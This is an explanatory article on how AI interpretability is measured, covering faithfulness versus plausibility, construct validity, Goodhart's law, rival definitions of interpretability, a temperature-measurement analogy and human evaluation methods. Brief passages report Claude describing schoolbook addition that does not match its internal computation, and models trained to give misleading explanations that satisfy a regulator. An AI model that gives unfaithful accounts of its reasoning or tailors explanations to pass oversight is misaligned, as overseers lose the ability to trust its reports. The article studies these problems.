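# Measuring whether AI models are understood: interpretability scores and how they diverge from understanding

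## What would a measure of understanding measure?

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to make AI models understandable to people. The word also means the degree to which a person can understand how or why a model behaves as it does. Researchers dispute what that understanding consists of and cannot measure it directly, so they use stand-ins such as readers' ratings, prediction tasks and computer-calculated scores. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, found more than 400 metrics for explanations in 362 sources and merged them into 41 groups.

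The models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic that turn an input into an output. A language model takes in text and produces the next word or part of a word. Training makes many small adjustments to the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that its outputs better fit a large set of examples. The network's method for adding or rhyming lies somewhere in those weights, rather than in rules that a person wrote. For each input, the network computes lists of numbers, called activations, at many internal points.

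Engineers can print every activation of a model whose weights they have, but it is hard to say what the numbers mean. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single unit often does several seemingly unrelated jobs. Much current work therefore breaks activations into features, which are patterns that often match something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyme.

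In this field, an explanation is anything offered to a reader as an account of a model's behaviour or inner workings. It may be a set of highlighted input words, a label for a feature, a diagram, or the model's own written reasoning. It may also be the output of a natural-language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one turns an activation into text and the other turns the text back into an activation.

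### A good explanation of the wrong thing

When Claude, Anthropic's language model, is asked for 36 + 59, it answers 95. When asked how it got the answer, it describes the method children learn at school, with a one to carry. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that one path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined. Claude's explanation is sound arithmetic, and most readers would accept it, but it does not describe what the network did. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain sums, but had to develop its own way of adding without such a guide.

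That verdict depends on the tracing, which is itself an explanation. Lindsey and colleagues draw their diagrams from a replacement model, a more readable network that imitates parts of Claude imperfectly, and they treat each diagram as a hypothesis. To test one, they alter features in the original model and observe how its output changes. When they replaced the Texas features with California features in a question about the state containing Dallas, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. They report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

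*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. A thought experiment in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) shows that the two qualities can vary independently. Suppose an explanation of system A is both faithful and convincing. If A is replaced with a system B that reaches the same answer by another route, the same text is just as convincing but no longer faithful.

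Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one matters most when someone acts on it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because it encourages the judge to rely on the model without justification. A model's written reasoning carries the same risk. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that such reasoning can read like a logical derivation and still omit factors that drove the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) reports that people often find a model's explanations of itself persuasive even when its prediction is wrong.

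Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. When people are asked to rate faithfulness, their ratings measure plausibility instead. Faithfulness is also not enough for understanding. Schuff and colleagues give the example of a perfect explanation in Spanish, which is useless to someone who reads only English. Understanding requires both an accurate account and a reader who can take it in, and a score may fail to measure either one.

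### Constructs, proxies and validity

Social scientists have faced this sort of problem for much longer, because intelligence and social class are no easier to observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) explains social scientists' vocabulary to computer scientists. A construct is a quality that one wants to measure but cannot observe directly, and a proxy measure is an observable quantity used in its place. For instance, income can serve as a proxy for socioeconomic status. It works passably for chief executives and baristas, but fails for an artist with a large fortune and a small income.

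A reliable measure tends to give the same result twice when the construct has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite an experienced New York teacher whose effectiveness score, calculated from his pupils' test results, was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching doesn't change that much in a year, so the score was unreliable. An interpretability score would be unreliable in the same way if two runs on the same feature label, with different sample texts, gave very different values.

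A measure can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Counting the words in an explanation gives the same number every time, but when Schuff and colleagues analysed which scores and human ratings vary together, explanation length formed its own group, separate from every rating. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, explain the difference by type of error, with random error affecting reliability and systematic error affecting validity.

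Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), it gets limited attention in AI evaluation. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree, argued for with several kinds of evidence. Content, convergent and predictive validity are three kinds that come up constantly in interpretability.

Content validity is the extent to which a measure covers the whole construct. For example, researchers attach labels to features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few items from a large learned dictionary. To score a label automatically, they usually give it to a language model and check how well that model predicts where the feature is active. Someone who understood the feature would presumably also know how it differs from its neighbours, but the score does not test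 that. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reports a collision rate of 82.1 percent in its corpus, where a collision is one description that fits several features. Domain experts with ample time wrote those labels, so automated labelling may well do worse, though the paper leaves that untested.

A test of convergent validity compares a measure with other measures of the same construct. The results in interpretability are discouraging. Schuff and colleagues cite a study of written explanations in which the best of 11 automatic scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.39 with human ratings, while human ratings of clarity and informativeness correlated with each other at 0.82. Tests of faithfulness also agree poorly with one another. They rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026)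 notes that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Even good agreement would not establish that a measure is valid. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that when language models are used as judges, a match with human judgements is weak evidence if the validity of those judgements is also doubtful. Interpretability has no universally accepted standard, so this limit applies to nearly every comparison in the field.

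A measure of understanding has predictive validity if it predicts other things that understanding should improve, such as a person's ability to forecast a model's outputs or notice its mistakes. Schuff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated one of two decision aids as more helpful but performed significantly better with the other. The ratings therefore lacked predictive validity for performance.

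User performance can also diverge from understanding. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better because they learn to trust the model when the highlights look nicer, but they learn nothing about how it works, since every highlight is false as a statement about the model.

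### Goodhart's law

People use scores to guide choices as well as to record results. Researchers publish the method with the highest score, and engineers train systems to raise it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down when officials start to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens.

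Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a score is imperfect, because selecting for the score also selects for the error in it. Suppose a researcher has a language model write fifty labels for one feature and keeps the label that scores highest. That label is probably better than the average one, but the sample texts probably also happened to suit it.

In the extremal variant, selecting for high scores leads to cases where the score no longer tracks what it was meant to measure. One example comes from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark in which a system receives passages from ten Wikipedia articles, answers a question and marks the sentences that support its answer. The marked sentences serve as the explanation. One score, recall, is the share of the annotators' chosen sentences that the system also marked. Among systems that mark a handful of sentences, higher recall plausibly means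 a more useful explanation. Schuff and colleagues built an artificial system that marks every sentence in all ten articles. Its recall is perfect by definition, but it doesn't show which sentences support the answer.

Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the link between a score and the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example, a teacher changes pupils' grades without adding to what they have learned. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar case in interpretability, in which a text generator learns from human-written explanations to justify another model's decisions. Resemblance to a human explanation might once have been weak evidence that the model making the decisions reasoned as a human would, but training the generator increases the resemblance without changing that model's reasoning.

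In the adversarial variant, a second party has its own goals. For example, a lender's model might rely on a factor the law forbids, while a regulator approves models whose explanations look acceptable. The lender can change the explanations without changing the decisions. This is technically feasible, as shown by work that Jacovi and Goldberg cite, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to copy another model's predictions while producing different explanations.

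### How much of a high score is error?

The regressional case allows an exact calculation. Let G be the understanding that an explanation really gives and M its score, with

M = G + ε,

where ε is the error. Assume that G and ε are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean zero, so that 0 stands for the average explanation. For normal variables, the expected value of G at a given score lies on a straight line through zero, and the slope of the line is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Because the error is independent of G, that covariance is simply var(G). The variance of M is var(G) + var(ε). Hence

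E[G | M = m] = m · var(G) / (var(G) + var(ε)).

If G and the error have equal variances, the slope is one half, and an explanation with a top score of 2 has an expected understanding of 1. On average, half of its lead over the average explanation is luck. If the error variance is three times that of G, the expected understanding falls to 0.5. When both variances equal 1, about 8 percent of the explanations that score exactly 2 give less understanding than the average one. The measure is unbiased in this example, and its correlation with understanding is fairly high, at 0.71. The shortfall comes from looking only at the top scores, and it grows in proportion to the score.

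Selecting by score still helps under these assumptions, because expected understanding always rises with the score. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) reach the same coefficient for selection above a high threshold when the goal varies more than the error and the two are independent. They also find that the correlation between score and goal within the selected group shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. So it is sensible to choose from the top group, but the ranking within it gives little information about understanding.

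Selecting for high scores can stop working when the error in the score has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values, though rare, are far more common than a normal curve allows. A power law is the standard example. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, take a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and add an independent power-law error to produce the score. As the threshold for selection rises, the expected goal first climbs, then drops sharply, back to what it would be without selection. The goal can contribute at most 1 to the score, so a huge score must consist almost entirely of error and gives almost no information about the goal. By their rough rule, a correlation of 0.9 between score and goal justifies selecting no fewer than the top 49 percent of candidates, and selecting the top 1 percent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995.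 If the goal has the heavier tail, optimisation remains useful, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the result.

It is hard to say which case applies to interpretability. Understanding probably has an upper limit, which is the unfavourable condition. But many interpretability scores are limited too, so the discrepancy between score and understanding has fixed limits and cannot follow a power law. The theorem then applies at most by analogy, to scores with loopholes that a few explanations exploit fully. Majka and El-Mhamdi note that in practice we have access to neither the goal nor the discrepancy, and they call for empirical work on the tails of real metrics.

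### Never valid, or no longer valid

A score can therefore fail in two ways. It may never have measured understanding, so it is misleading even for explanations that nobody has selected or tuned. Or it may have tracked understanding fairly well until people started using it to choose explanations or train models.

To detect a score that was never valid, researchers need a test that the explanation can fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this a condition for any check of an explanation, and cites the finding that some methods give the same output after the model's weights are replaced with random numbers. Such output cannot explain what the model learned, so if it still scores highly, the score is measuring something else. A single test of this kind cannot show that a score has lost its validity. For that, researchers have to compare the score with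 an independent measure, either before and after the pressure or across lightly and heavily optimised explanations.

Schuff and colleagues come close to such a comparison. They had 75 crowdworkers judge ten real HotpotQA systems and five artificial ones, with five people per system and 25 questions per person. Most correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5. The public leaderboard ranks systems by a score that combines whether the answer is correct with how much the system's supporting sentences overlap with the annotators'. Across successive twelve-month windows of submission dates, this score's correlation with the human ratings went from moderately positive to negative.

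They attribute the decline to Goodhart's law, which fits, but the evidence is thin. With ten real systems, each window can hold only a few, and a rank correlation over so few is unstable. Later systems may also have differed from earlier ones for reasons unrelated to the leaderboard. The ratings recorded how helpful the explanations seemed, so the decline was in the score's link with perceived quality. The score was never a measure of faithfulness, because overlap with sentences that annotators picked doesn't show how the system reached its answer. A score can therefore lose its validity for one construct, such as perceived quality, without ever having been valid for another, such as faithfulness.

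A score that never tracked understanding needs replacing even if people use it carefully, but one that lost its validity may still serve as a check if nobody selects or trains on it. Schuff and colleagues suspect that ranking systems on several scores at once would have slowed the decline on HotpotQA, but they did not test this.

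## Can interpretability be compared without an agreed definition?

People who build models often call one kind more interpretable than another. The most common claim is about linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and add up the results. Many researchers prefer them to neural networks because they seem easier to understand. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noted that papers kept making this claim without defining "interpretable". Either everyone agreed on an unwritten definition, or the term was ill-defined and the claims only looked scientific. His reading of the literature suggested the latter.

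Ten years on, researchers have not agreed on a definition of interpretability. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a 2026 survey, finds no formal definition and notes that the meaning often depends on the field of application and the audience. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the field's scope and standards are still evolving. Writers who distinguish "interpretability" from "explainability" draw the line in different places. This matters for measurement because a score can only be valid as a measure of a particular construct, and researchers disagree about what that construct is.

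### Several ideas under one word

Lipton found at least four ideas of interpretability in use. The first, which he calls simulatability, is that a person could take an input and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. Later work uses the word more loosely for how well a reader can predict a model's outputs. The second, decomposability, is that each part of the model means something to a person. The third, algorithmic transparency, is that people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for instance, that it always reaches the same solution. The fourth requires only that the model allow useful explanations after the fact, as when a diagnostic system points to similar past cases without showing how it works.

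These ideas give different answers about linear models. Linear models have more algorithmic transparency than neural networks, but nobody can work through a linear model with many thousands of inputs in a reasonable time. Linear models also often need heavily engineered inputs to match a network's accuracy, and a coefficient means little to a reader who doesn't know what its input stands for. A network usually works on raw words or pixels, which people recognise. Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable. He also points out that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. We still accept one another's explanations, even though how someone decides may be quite separate from how they explain the decision.

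Lipton asks only that anyone who makes a claim about interpretability say which idea they mean. The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further and doubts that interpretability should be a requirement for AI at all, according to Pedeferri (2021), whose *Against Interpretability* summarises her article of the same name. Defining an interpretable system as one that people can understand leaves "understand" undefined. It is also unclear whether people should understand the prediction, the inner workings, or the reasons that would justify the prediction. An account of the inner workings may not supply those reasons. For example, someone who explains their answer by describing how their neurons fired has given a cause but no justification.

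Krishnan also argues that people want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as fairness or reliability, so they should pursue those goals directly with whatever tools work. This is good advice when the goal is easy to test. For example, a bank that wants equal error rates for men and women can count the errors. The advice helps less in the cases that Lipton thinks create the demand for interpretability, where people care about something they can't express as a formula, such as whether a hiring system is ethical. They can't test for such a goal directly, so looking at how the system decides may be the best substitute. According to Pedeferri, Krishnan does not claim a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

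The dependence on audience is harder to avoid. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, treat interpretability as user-defined and dependent on the problem. They class common proprietary language models as uninterpretable because users have no access to their internals. The company's engineers do have access, so the same model can be partly interpretable to them and not at all to a customer. The goal matters too, since an engineer fixing a fault needs to know what caused a decision, while a rejected loan applicant may need to know the justification for it.

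Demichelis (2026), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, gives a more radical reason for doubt, based on a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, but cannot determine precisely what the word refers to, because it could mean the rabbit, some part of it, or a stage in its life. Demichelis sees the same indeterminacy in machines and concludes that we can only ever have partial interpretations, which never fully explain the underlying rules. Even if he is right, interpretations can still be compared, because one partial interpretation can be better than another, for example by predicting more of what the model does.

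### Two attempts at a definition

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, try to answer the sceptics with a formal definition. They call it inference equivariance. Let m be the model, h the user's own way of reaching an answer, and τ a translation from the model's terms into the user's. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input x,

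h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x)).

In words, two procedures must give the same answer. In the first, the model computes its output and someone translates the output into words. In the second, someone translates the input into words and the user works out the answer. In the paper's example, a model receives two numbers describing a picture of a digit. The input (0, 0) translates as "not a one, not red", and the model outputs 1, which translates as "even". A user who knows that the digit is a zero also answers "even", so the two procedures agree for this picture.

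The definition accommodates much of what the sceptics say. It makes interpretability relative to a user, because h differs from person to person. It also allows for degrees, since the routes may agree on some inputs and not on others. Models could then be compared by the share of inputs on which the routes agree, but that share depends on how often each input occurs. If the routes agree on all routine cases for one model and on all rare emergencies for another, which model scores higher depends on the mix of cases, which the definition doesn't specify.

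Checking the definition directly is hopeless for all but tiny models. Agreement on a sample of inputs does not guarantee agreement on the rest, so the check has to cover every possible input, and the number of inputs grows exponentially. A black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion checks per second this would take about 40 trillion years. (Barbiero and colleagues say that the table would have more entries than the universe has atoms. That is an overstatement, since the usual estimate is around 10⁸⁰ atoms, but a picture of 17 by 17 pixels would get there.)

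Their main theorem gives two necessary and sufficient conditions for a shorter check. First, a smaller set of concepts must carry all the information in the pixels that bears on the task. Second, the translation must be sound, meaning that the user's word applies to the same objects as the model's concept. "Red" can become the Latin "rubrum" but not "unum", which means "one". With ten yes-or-no concepts, the check shrinks from 2¹⁰⁰ cases to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

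This is useful to someone designing a model around named concepts. For a model that already exists, much of the difficulty is in meeting the conditions, because someone has to find the concepts, show that they leave nothing out, and show that the translation holds for every object. Barbiero and colleagues say that in practice people look for sound translations by bringing the model's concepts as close as they can to a reference set. The guarantee therefore depends on how good that reference set is.

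The basic definition also depends only on inputs and outputs. Claude and a schoolchild use different methods to add 36 and 59, but both get 95, so the two routes agree. By this definition, Claude's addition is interpretable to the child, at least for the sums Claude gets right, even though the child doesn't know how Claude adds. The version with concepts checks a stage in between, which helps if the model really uses those concepts.

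In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) try to define what it means for an explanation to match how a model reaches its answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal workings. They argue that a network which has learned something general already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the steps by which it computes an answer. If so, outside explanations can be right or wrong about those steps. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the model's actual activations there, over some chosen set of inputs. For example, the explanation that Claude adds by carrying the one could be behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

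Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a good case that explanatory faithfulness is well defined, or nearly so. Someone must still decide how to measure "closely" and how much each layer counts, and different choices could reverse the ranking of two explanations. The larger gap is between faithfulness and understanding. A complete copy of the network matches its activations perfectly but doesn't help anyone understand it. They recognise this, and look for explanations that compress the model's behaviour in a way that helps people understand it. They add that a zip file does not obviously give more understanding than the original file. In their view, the whole project depends on the conjecture that networks have compact explanations people can follow.

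Inference equivariance compares models for a given user by whether the answers agree, while explanatory faithfulness compares explanations of a given model by whether the steps agree. A researcher could accept both definitions and still not know which of two models people understand better.

### Classifying, comparing and measuring

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that science often advances by replacing a vague concept with a more exact one, a step he called explication, according to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on him. The new concept should be exact, simple, fruitful for research and similar to the old one, but it need not cover the same cases. For example, ordinary speakers once counted whales as fish, and biologists gained by excluding them. Several explications of one concept can exist side by side for different purposes, and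 the choice between them depends on their usefulness. On this view, there need not be one correct definition of interpretability, and inference equivariance and explanatory faithfulness can both be good replacements for parts of what the word means.

Carnap and Carl Hempel, another philosopher of science, also distinguished three kinds of concept. A classifying concept sorts things into groups, such as warm and not warm. A comparative concept puts them in order, as "warmer than" does. A quantitative concept assigns numbers, as in 25 degrees. In many important cases, scientists had the classifying concept first and the quantitative one last. People debating interpretability tend to skip the comparative concept. Critics show that nobody can say what makes a model interpretable, and researchers publish numbers, but people often want to know only whether one model is easier to understand than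 another.

According to *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement*, the physicist's first condition for any measurement is an ordering that someone has shown to be transitive (if A comes before B and B before C, then A comes before C) and asymmetrical (A and B cannot each come before the other). Hempel's account of comparative concepts also requires that, for any two things, either one comes first or they tie. "Longer than" meets these conditions for rods, at least roughly, but nobody has shown that "more interpretable than" meets them for models.

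A ranking alone supports fewer conclusions than people often draw from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10. The numbers give only the order, so the gap between 2 and 3 need not equal the gap between 8 and 9. Opinion ratings have the same problem, which affects their averages. Suppose two readers rate how well they understand each of two models on a five-step scale. They give model X a 3 and a 3, and model Y a 1 and a 4, so X has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. If the five steps are relabeled 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8, which preserves their order, X's average stays at 3 but Y's rises to 4. If the ratings only express an order, neither result is more correct than the other.

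### How people measured temperature before they could define it

People can compare things before they agree on a definition, as they did with temperature. They could tell hot from cold by touch, and they built instruments that ordered things from cold to hot, long before physicists had a theory of what temperature is. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

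The early difficulties of measuring temperature resemble those of measuring interpretability. NYU lecture notes on Chang's book reproduce a comparison of thermometers filled with different liquids, each marked 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three columns rise together, so in these readings the thermometers show the same thing as hotter but differ on how much hotter it is. To decide which liquid was right, people needed a law connecting the height of the liquid to the temperature, and to test the law they needed to know the temperature already. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. One proposed solution was to mix equal amounts of freezing and boiling water and see which thermometer read 50. But the mixture is at 50 only if water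 takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at every temperature, and nobody could check that without a thermometer they trusted. Interpretability researchers have the same problem when they infer understanding from how well people predict a model, because they can't test the link between prediction and understanding without another measure of understanding.

In the nineteenth century, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when their construction varied. He found that air thermometers did this better than other types. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* reports Chang's view that this consistency was a minimal condition for treating temperature as measurable, because one situation cannot have several incompatible temperatures. It was not final proof, and scientists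 had to judge when the agreement was good enough. Chang calls the general process epistemic iteration. Researchers start from beliefs they cannot fully justify, use them to build an instrument, and then use the instrument to correct the beliefs. For example, people first trusted thermometers because the readings fit what they felt by touch, but they later trusted thermometers over touch when lukewarm water felt hot to a cold hand.

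This refutes the claim that nobody can compare models until everyone agrees what interpretability is, but it doesn't show that current comparisons are sound. The temperature example worked because the instruments agreed, and *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) turns such agreement into a test. A quantity is well defined only if all legitimate ways of measuring it give the same result, apart from differences that the type of scale permits. Disagreement that varies with the quantity itself is a failure of measurement, not just noise. On a scale that expresses only order, the instruments need only produce the same order, as the three liquids in the table do.

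Interpretability as a whole seems not to meet even this low standard. Schuff and colleagues describe two decision aids that ranked in one order on ratings and in the opposite order on performance. Thermometers had one comparable problem. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 to about 4 °C, so a water thermometer puts temperatures in that range in the wrong order. But mercury, alcohol and air thermometers all gave the opposite order, so it was clear which instrument to drop. Interpretability has no such majority of instruments that give the same order.

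A defender of the analogy could say that ratings and performance measure different things. Žliobaitė allows for this, since a device that records surface temperature is not an alternative to one that records air temperature. That reply seems fair, but a defender who makes it concedes Lipton's point, because "interpretability" would then be a name for several quantities, each perhaps with its own workable order.

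Temperature also had two advantages that interpretability lacks. First, the temperature of a bath is the same whoever reads the thermometer, but how understandable a model is depends on who is trying to understand it. Researchers can deal with this by studying one kind of reader, though they then have to repeat the work for every other kind. Second, water was not being optimised to produce better thermometer readings. If models are optimised for an interpretability score, Goodhart's law implies that scores that once agreed may stop agreeing.

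### Three models and no winner

If interpretability is several quantities, researchers need a way to combine the rankings of models that those quantities produce, and this can fail even when each ranking is sound. Suppose one group of readers tries three models, A, B and C, on tests of how easily readers can predict the model's output, how quickly they can read its description, and how often they find errors planted in it.

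| Test | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of prediction | A | B | C |
| Speed of reading | B | C | A |
| Error-finding | C | A | B |

If one model counts as more interpretable than another when it wins on most of the tests, the results may not form a ranking. Suppose models A, B and C are tested on prediction, error-finding and reading. A beats B on prediction and error-finding, B beats C on prediction and reading, and C beats A on reading and error-finding. The relation is then not transitive, so it does not amount to a comparative concept. In voting theory this is called Condorcet's paradox. It need not happen often. If the rankings on the three tests were random and independent, it would happen one time in 18. But nobody can rule it out in advance, which makes the rule a poor basis for ranking models.

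If readers find a fourth model, D, harder to predict, slower to read and harder to check than the other three, we can safely call it the least interpretable of the four for these readers, whatever weight anyone gives to each test. This rule is stricter than a majority. One model counts as more interpretable than another only if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. The relation is transitive and asymmetrical, and it uses only the order on each test, so relabelling the scales doesn't change it. It lacks connection because it doesn't rank A against B. Mathematicians call such a relation a partial order.

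A partial order lets researchers discard D and report that each of the other three is best at something. To name a winner or rank all four, they need to weight the tests. If each model gets 3 points for first place on a test, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last, then A, B and C all score 6 with equal weights. If prediction counts double, A wins with 9 points to B's 8 and C's 7. B wins if reading speed counts double, and C wins if error-finding does. A hospital that wants its doctors to catch mistakes has a good reason to choose C, but a user with a different goal might not. This part of Krishnan's argument still holds, because the choice among A, B and C has to come from the goal.

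More tests make this harder. If the results were independent coin tosses, one of two models would win all three tests with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or one in four. With ten tests, the chance falls to one in 512. Real tests may well agree more often than coin tosses do, and a partial order would then rank more pairs of models. Still, requiring a win on each of the 41 groups of metrics in *Unifying VXAI* would probably make it impossible to rank any models. Requiring the same result for several kinds of reader has a similar effect. The partial order is useful only if researchers first settle on a few tests that matter for the purpose.

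### Comparing models within one family

In practice, researchers often avoid the problem by comparing only models of the same type. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 methods that are meant to be interpretable by design on 216 datasets. They decided that interpretability is "not directly comparable across heterogeneous model classes", and ranked the methods mainly by how well they predict. For interpretability, they used what they call structural proxies. The proxy for a linear model is sparsity, meaning how few coefficients are nonzero. For a decision tree, which reaches its prediction through a series of questions, the proxy is the size of the tree.

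Their table of methods shows why they stopped there. It assigns each method a main kind of interpretability, using the three kinds of transparency in Lipton's paper. Linear models count as decomposable, decision trees as simulatable, and a method that predicts from the most similar past cases as algorithmically transparent. The methods are therefore interpretable in different senses, and there is no common scale for comparing a linear model's twenty coefficients with a decision tree's twenty questions. The study cannot show which of the 16 methods is the most interpretable, but it can show practitioners what they give up for simplicity. For example, Billa and colleagues report that methods that explicitly optimise for sparse structure take significantly longer to train.

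A common unit might be the length of the shortest complete description of a model, which Gambhir and colleagues use as an analogy for interpretability. It would apply to both decision trees and linear models, but no general procedure can compute the shortest description, and its length depends on the language used. A physicist can write Newton's law of gravity in one line because the symbols are already familiar, but a complete description for someone who doesn't know them would be much longer. A shorter description can also be less clear, as when text is compressed into a zip file.

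Within one family, size is a better guide, but it can still mislead. Lipton notes that a tree may have a huge number of nodes (its questions and final answers) while any single prediction uses only a few of them. A balanced tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions for every prediction has 2,047 nodes. A lopsided tree of 50 questions in a row, where one answer to each question ends the process and the other leads to the next question, has only 101 nodes, but a prediction can take up to 50 questions. The node count makes the lopsided tree look about twenty times simpler. A reader who wants to follow one decision might still prefer the balanced tree, while one who wants to survey the whole model would probably prefer the lopsided one.

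The safest comparison is between a decision tree and a pruned version of it. The pruned tree has fewer nodes and none of its paths is longer, so it is at least as easy to work through. Even this reasoning fails for linear models, because removing an input changes what the other coefficients mean. In Lipton's example, a model predicts a person's risk of flu from inputs that include vaccination. The vaccination coefficient may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. If people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated, a model without those inputs can make the vaccine look harmful. Leaving out the inputs makes the model easier to calculate by hand but also easier to misread.

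A short model can mislead readers even when it describes the data correctly. Lipton cites a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. Anyone can read the rule "asthma lowers the risk" and predict how the model will apply it. But a doctor who used the rule to decide who needs less care would make a dangerous mistake, and counting the model's nodes or coefficients would not reveal the problem.

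A model can also score well on size without being any easier to understand. Suppose an engineer has to deliver a decision tree with as few nodes as possible. The engineer can train a large neural network to produce a risk score, then build a tree that only checks whether the score is above 0.5. This tree has three nodes, but almost everything a reader would want to understand is in the network that produces the score. Counting nodes is a fair way to compare trees only if they use the same inputs and the reader understands what those inputs mean.

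## How is understanding of a model tested with people?

Researchers can test understanding by giving people a task that they should do better if they understand the model. This is more direct than counting the model's parts, which can't establish that anyone understands it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels, according to whether people take part and how realistic their task is.

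### Three levels and what they cost

In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task. To test explanations meant to help doctors diagnose patients, for example, researchers have doctors make diagnoses with them and count the errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard success at this level as strong evidence, because the experiment directly tests whether the system serves its purpose. They also want a comparison with explanations written by people, to see how much a good human explanation would have helped. This level is the most expensive because experts are scarce and their time costs more. Giving experts only part of the task can save money and make more of them willing to participate.

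In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simpler task, and they need not be experts. For example, members of the public might read an explanation and predict the model's output. This costs less and allows many more participants. The method suits general questions, such as which explanations people can follow under severe time pressure. However, results from the public may not hold for experts such as doctors.

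A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute some formal property, such as the number of nodes in a decision tree, and use it as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. This avoids the expense of participants and the wait for ethical approval.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a proxy most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated it, though they also allow its use when a method is immature or experiments on people would be unethical. Human-grounded tests need a similar check, because the simplified task has to keep whatever matters in the real one. A claim based on node counts therefore depends on earlier evidence that people find trees with fewer nodes easier to work with in a simplified task, and that the same trees help doctors or loan officers in their jobs.

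To find such links, Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. Each cell would record how well people did the task with that method. Patterns in the table could show which tasks need similar explanations, perhaps because users have equally little time or because they need to understand one decision rather than the whole model. They expect the table to be expensive because every cell would require an experiment in a real application.

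### Predicting what the model will do

In forward simulation, a participant sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. The correct response is whatever the model produces, even if the model is wrong.

High accuracy on this task is weak evidence of understanding, because people can often predict an accurate model by solving the problem themselves. Suppose a model classifies 95 percent of animal photographs correctly. Someone who recognises the animals and knows nothing about the model will also predict its output about 95 percent of the time. Researchers therefore measure the simulation gain:

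gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

If participants predict 60 percent of outputs without explanations and 75 percent with them, the gain is 15 points.

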